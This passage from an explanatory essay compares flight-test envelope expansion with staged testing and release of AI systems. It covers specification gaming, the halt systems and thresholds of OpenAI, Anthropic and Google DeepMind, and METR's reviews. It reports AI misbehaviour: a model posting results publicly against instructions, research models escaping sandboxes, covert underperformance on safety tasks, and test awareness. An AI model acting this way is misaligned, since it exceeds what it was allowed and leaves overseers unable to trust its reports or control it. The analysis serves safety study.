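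Suppose that record confirms weak brakes. The corrected model then predicts a stop in 21.6 metres at 12 metres per second, and the team tests this prediction before going faster. The team shouldn't go straight to 13.6 metres per second, because the new value of a comes from a single stop. If repeated stops show that the deceleration can be as low as 4.4 metres per second squared, the verifier should use that value, which lowers the highest safe speed to about 13.3 metres per second.

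### How many trials are enough

Counting failures takes many more trials than comparing distances. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 stops without a failure, the team can therefore put the failure rate at no more than about 1 percent.

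If the team extends the range in ten steps, each with its own trials, all ten upper limits on the failure rate have to be right. To be 95 percent confident of this, the team can allow each limit only a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong. After n stops without a failure, the limit for a step is then about 5.3/n, so showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes 530 failure-free stops per step, or 5,300 altogether.

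Road testing for rare accidents takes an impractical number of miles. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that they have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, who have about one per 100 million miles. This fits the 3/n rule, which assumes no fatal accidents during those miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends combining road tests with evidence from verification. For example, a subsystem that only has to bring the car to a safe stop can avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

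The 3/n rule also assumes that all the trials come from the same conditions. Three hundred stops on one dry afternoon provide a lot of evidence about how the brakes perform in dry weather, but very little about how they perform in other weather. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) divides a vehicle's record into slices, such as dry daytime driving in a city at 10 to 15 metres per second with one software version. Even within a slice, successive decisions affect one another, so the trials are only approximately independent.

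The records also have to distinguish kinds of failure. A safety monitor can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two errors of each kind. If the log gives only the total of four failures, nobody can tell how many were needless stops and how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Labelling the errors can also be difficult, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary.

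Salako and Muhammad also mention a method by Bishop and colleagues that limits early use of a vehicle and relaxes the limit as safe operation accumulates. The 3/n rule gives a rough version of this. After 3,000 trips without a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, so a further 50 trips would carry at most about a 5 percent risk of a failure. This works only for more trips of the same kind. In a new region, the old trips no longer count directly, so the team needs the proof and the measured quantities to justify the first few trials.

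### Harms that appear too slowly

A test step may last hours or days, but some harms take months to appear. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may behave more aggressively around driverless cars after getting used to them. A two-week trial would end before the drivers' behavior had changed.

Brake wear is an easier case. Suppose the vehicle's brakes lose 10 percent of their strength over a year. The loss during a one-day trial would be far too small to measure. By the end of the year, a vehicle cleared to 13.6 metres per second would need 29 metres to stop from that speed, leaving only 1 metre to spare.

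Approval for a limited time is a reasonable answer to this. The team could require a new brake measurement every month and let the clearance lapse without one. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple calculation that favours short periods. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

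$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ten decisions a second and an ε of one in a million, the lower bound on the probability of safety is about 96 percent for an hour but only 42 percent for a full day. The real probability may be much higher, because many model errors are harmless.

Re-running the same proof on the same model every month would achieve little, however, so each renewal has to include new measurements, and somebody has to know what to measure. The team can handle brake wear this way because it is a familiar problem, but a slow harm that nobody has thought of could continue through any number of renewals.

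### Systems that exploit the specification

Unlike the air around a test aircraft, an AI system trained to achieve a goal may find behaviour that satisfies the written specification but defeats its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Suppose the vehicle has to stop for every obstacle its sensor detects and gets a higher score for faster deliveries. It might learn to prefer routes along glass walls, which the sensor often fails to detect. It would then meet its specification but might still hit a glass door.

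Small steps offer less protection here, because a system may find a loophole suddenly, perhaps only once the larger range makes one available.

One reply is to use conservative specifications, which forbid some harmless actions to exclude harmful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so it gains nothing by pushing further. This removes the pressure from the safety specification, but the vehicle in the example still gets a higher score for speed.

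Ammann makes a stricter proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier would confirm that a solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it almost no way to hide something harmful in its output. This could suit a narrowly defined calculation, but a vehicle usually has many acceptable routes. Ammann would accept a weaker version that limits how much choice the system has.

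She also points out that the verifier doesn't always need a complete definition of safety, because with run-time assurance it can just check whether the backup could still recover. This makes the specification easier to write, but the backup too would need information about the glass door.

### Doubts about world models

Some critics think that adequate world models can't be built for most of the systems people worry about. A commenter on Ammann's essay, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their framework, calls the approach "vaporware". The commenter argues that it suits only closed, well-understood domains, and that anyone who really believed in the guarantee would see no point in monitoring the system while it runs. Another commenter asks how anyone could model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI system won't exploit it.

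Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It may be enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without knowing what it will be. She gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers modeled by adding three imaginary springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, though there was no proven limit on the model's errors.

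A cautious model can also be too vague to use. A model that puts the robot vehicle's deceleration between 1 and 6 metres per second squared is almost certainly right, but it allows a top speed of only 6.8 metres per second. Careful trials can narrow the range to between 4.4 and 4.9 metres per second squared, which raises the allowed top speed to 13.3 metres per second. Stepwise testing therefore helps to build the world model as well as check it.

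Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reply to the claim that testing avoids the problem. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker, because the system's knowledge may not be in a form that people can read or check. A system can also do harm without understanding the world well, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes.

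The objection to monitoring seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on assumptions, and the stopping test shows why someone has to keep checking them. But the critic is right that the word "guaranteed" can easily give the impression that no checking is needed.

Ammann accepts much of the criticism about scope. She recommends the approach for domains with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it less suitable where outcomes depend on what individual people do. She doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

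## Staged release of general-purpose AI models

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write software and work alone on a computer for hours. Nobody has proved that they behave safely or could list all the conditions in which people use them. Their developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model, release it to a few people, and then release it to more. This staged release is the closest of the companies' practices to envelope expansion.

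### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model has to pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, it runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from outside systems. For staff use, OpenAI adds close monitoring and tests of whether the model does what people intend. For release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse.

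These steps are enormous by flight-test standards. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a model 20 tasks a day for a month, and a serious failure occurs once in 10 million tasks. The trial has about a 6 percent chance of revealing the failure. Once 10 million customers use the model at the same rate, it happens about 20 times a day. A company can break this step into smaller ones by admitting customers gradually, as Waymo did with its freeway riders.

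Limited releases have exposed problems that earlier tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one such release, in which a limited group of staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods while OpenAI monitored it. In one case, the model was told to post results only to an internal chat channel, but it also posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to keep track of instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious repeat of the failures.

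This follows the flight-test cycle, but the check before the restart was weak. OpenAI replayed a small number of situations where the model had already misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But it had used similar failures to design those safeguards, so the replay was somewhat like checking a corrected aircraft model against the data used to correct it. The weeks of staff use afterwards are better evidence of how well the safeguards work.

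Retreating to safer conditions is also harder for a company than for a pilot. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already copied its results. The results were harmless, but a company couldn't recall something more dangerous either once others had copied it.

Task length is one variable a company could raise in steps. Suppose 300 one-hour sessions pass without an unwanted action. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be 1 percent per hour, which would give a 100-hour session a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. The actual chance could be higher, since OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well as tasks got longer. Extending sessions from one hour to four and then to a day would show whether the hourly failure rate was rising.

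### Halting a training run

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment reached an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It decided to abandon that model and start a new run.

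This was the second pause in two months. In August, OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central halt system the company now has, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the halt system itself fails, which is the right design because in September a broken shutdown left the model running.

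The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. If detection and acknowledgement took as long as they did in September, a model would run for almost 19 minutes, compared with about 2 hours 48 minutes that day. OpenAI has also tried to shorten detection and acknowledgement. Training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if the monitoring detects contact with the internet. An automatic stop failed in September, so this one needs regular tests.

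OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming, which were to validate the fixes and complete more adversarial testing. At Edwards, the commander who approved the test would have had to agree to resume it.

Both incidents happened in the research stage, which is supposed to be the most protected. Flight crews begin in the part of the envelope where they trust their predictions most. But engineers have to let a model try to break into computers to find out whether it can, so the first stage may include some of the most hazardous tests.

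### Thresholds written in advance

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. "Critical" capability could open new routes, and requires safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), it assesses its model Argon against them in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Many companies also undertake to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.)

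AI companies set capability thresholds before they have results, just as flight-test teams set continuation criteria. But a flight-test team chooses the next speed and then measures what happens there, whereas an AI company chooses the computing power and training data and finds out afterwards how capable the model has become. The company can therefore pass a threshold before it knows it has done so.

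OpenAI concluded that its Astra model required safeguards during development only after some of that development had happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, which requires such safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra did reach that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

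One remedy is to test copies of a model saved during training, which would serve as intermediate test points. Another is to act on a forecast. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models.

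NASA's X-56A team similarly retuned the controller if the estimated margin at the *next* speed was too low. The team could check that estimate soon afterwards because it measured the same margin on the next flight. Research speed is much harder to measure. In August, Anthropic used double the rate of progress before AI assistance as its threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025. Careful readers of this evidence could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because researchers were probably already getting some help from AI during the earlier period and many research tasks aren't well specified.

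In August, Anthropic judged that its models of July 15 were below the threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Who can move a threshold

The companies that must obey these thresholds also write them. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes two thresholds updated since the February report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its whole safety framework in the same month Astra approached the top level.

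Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it. An internal safety group advises on whether safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

None of this proves that anyone is cheating. OpenAI was tightening its controls in August, and a threshold written before anyone had seen such models may well be badly worded. Flight-test teams revise their limits too. But a company under commercial pressure, as Gulfstream was with the G650, will find revisions that let it proceed more convincing than those that don't. At Edwards, somebody outside the test team normally decides whether a change is major. An AI company could get part of that protection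 by publishing how its current model scores under both the old threshold and the new one.

### A score above the trend

Google DeepMind has an internal index of its models' capabilities. The trend in the index gives a rough prediction that the company can compare with each new model's score. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the index had risen at a steady rate but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

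A flight-test team would next test the explanation. If more computing power accounts for the difference, engineers should be able to say how much it adds and predict the next model's score before training it. The test matters because there is a competing explanation. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November the head of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, since he may have had other models in mind, but they would lead to different forecasts.

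When an aircraft's damping comes out lower than predicted, everybody in the control room is worried. An AI model that is more capable than predicted may be closer to a danger threshold, but it is also a better product, so it takes some discipline to treat the result as a mismatch with the prediction.

A deeper problem with using one number is that it can hide a large change in a single ability. In an invented example, a model scores 60 out of 100 for software, 60 for biology and 30 for hacking, an average of 50. The trend predicts an average of 55 for its successor, which scores 62, 61 and 45. The successor's average of 56 is only a point above the prediction, but its hacking score has risen by half. Engineers can track the three scores separately, but then they have to decide which abilities to score, and they have no equivalent of the physical theory from which aircraft designers know to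 watch dynamic pressure.

Tests can also saturate: once models solve nearly everything in a test, a slightly better model and a far better one get almost the same score. The X-1's Mach meter had a similar fault near Mach 1. A blog summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

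### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, and has tended to agree with their conclusions while doubting the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and wording, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the research.

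The October review was about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again thought the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, with less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

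A safety argument based on a model's limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's main business is building more capable models, so its own success reduces the safety margin. A flight-test team in that position would want a separate reason for confidence before taking the next step.

METR's review was published on October 20 and assessed models as they stood on July 15, 97 days earlier, so it could not have influenced a decision made in July. At Edwards, the board meets before the flight. Anthropic also has a review before staff start using a new model.

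METR's access has varied too. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing, and their conclusions didn't change. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, with no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic redacted more when METR had more access. In the November assessment of research speed, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning.

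*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it is small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism of METR's authority seems right. But METR has twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and has suggested that the company missed its own threshold, which counts against the idea that METR is too friendly with the company to criticise it.

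The safety board at Edwards can't force a test team to make changes either, but its risk rating can mean that a more senior commander makes the decision. With METR's findings, the decision stays within Anthropic.

### When a model affects its own measurements

A language model, unlike a wing in a flutter test, may behave differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested, and it may do worse than it could. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

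This undermines the 3/n rule, which works only if the tests resemble ordinary use. If the model can tell tests from ordinary use, even 300,000 tests without a failure may reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use. Google's Argon report examines both awareness of tests and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited partly because models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

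Monitoring real use helps because there is no separate test for the model to detect, but it works only if the model can't predict which actions the monitor will miss. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment. The review might find mistakes, but it is not independent evidence that Claude is safe.

### Flight testing as a model for AI

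In *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023), Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer who used to test remotely piloted aircraft at Edwards, explicitly proposes envelope expansion for AI. He recommends starting from the "heart of the envelope" and building up, as aircraft testers do. Test results would then set the limits for ordinary users, and software could enforce those limits or at least warn when someone exceeds them.

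O'Connor admits that the comparison is imperfect. An AI system has far more variables than an aircraft, the same input can produce different outputs, and a system that keeps learning has an envelope that keeps changing. He hopes that better instruments and decades of experience will reduce the first of these problems, as they have in medicine. Software companies also tolerate more risk because they can fix a program faster than a prototype aircraft. But engineers may have to repeat old tests after each fix, as with the X-62A's AI pilots.

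*Certified Safe* (2024) takes more from aircraft certification than from test flying. It proposes that a developer leave the training stage only after giving a new regulator a final version of the model, a "certification basis" and a plan for showing compliance. Aircraft makers already prepare documents with these names. Ideally, the developer would finish these documents at about the same time as the training, but they would probably come later, because tests of the partly trained model may inform them. Writing them later is practical, but it loses some of the protection of setting a criterion before anyone has seen the result.

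Others doubt that AI testing can reach aviation's standard. OpenAI wants to build "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says that matching the rigour of those fields is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If abilities appear suddenly, smaller steps give less warning. A guidebook from the US Department of Defense (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. Flight-test teams can't test everything either, but physics usually lets them infer what happens between two test points, whereas AI engineers have no comparable theory.

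Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic difficulty: there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training has only taught it to pass such tests. Cotra therefore thinks that discussion of outside auditors has got ahead of the science. Even an independent board with full powers would have no measure for loss of control equivalent to damping in flight tests.

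The comparison with flight testing works better for an AI system with a narrower job. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers first declare a bounded mission for an AI agent, then sample its situations systematically and report how much of the mission they have covered. A team could do this for an agent that may only edit the code of one program, offline, for up to four hours, whereas nobody can say what fraction of all possible situations a chatbot has faced. Letting the agent work for eight hours, or connecting it to the internet, would then be a visible extension that somebody has to approve.
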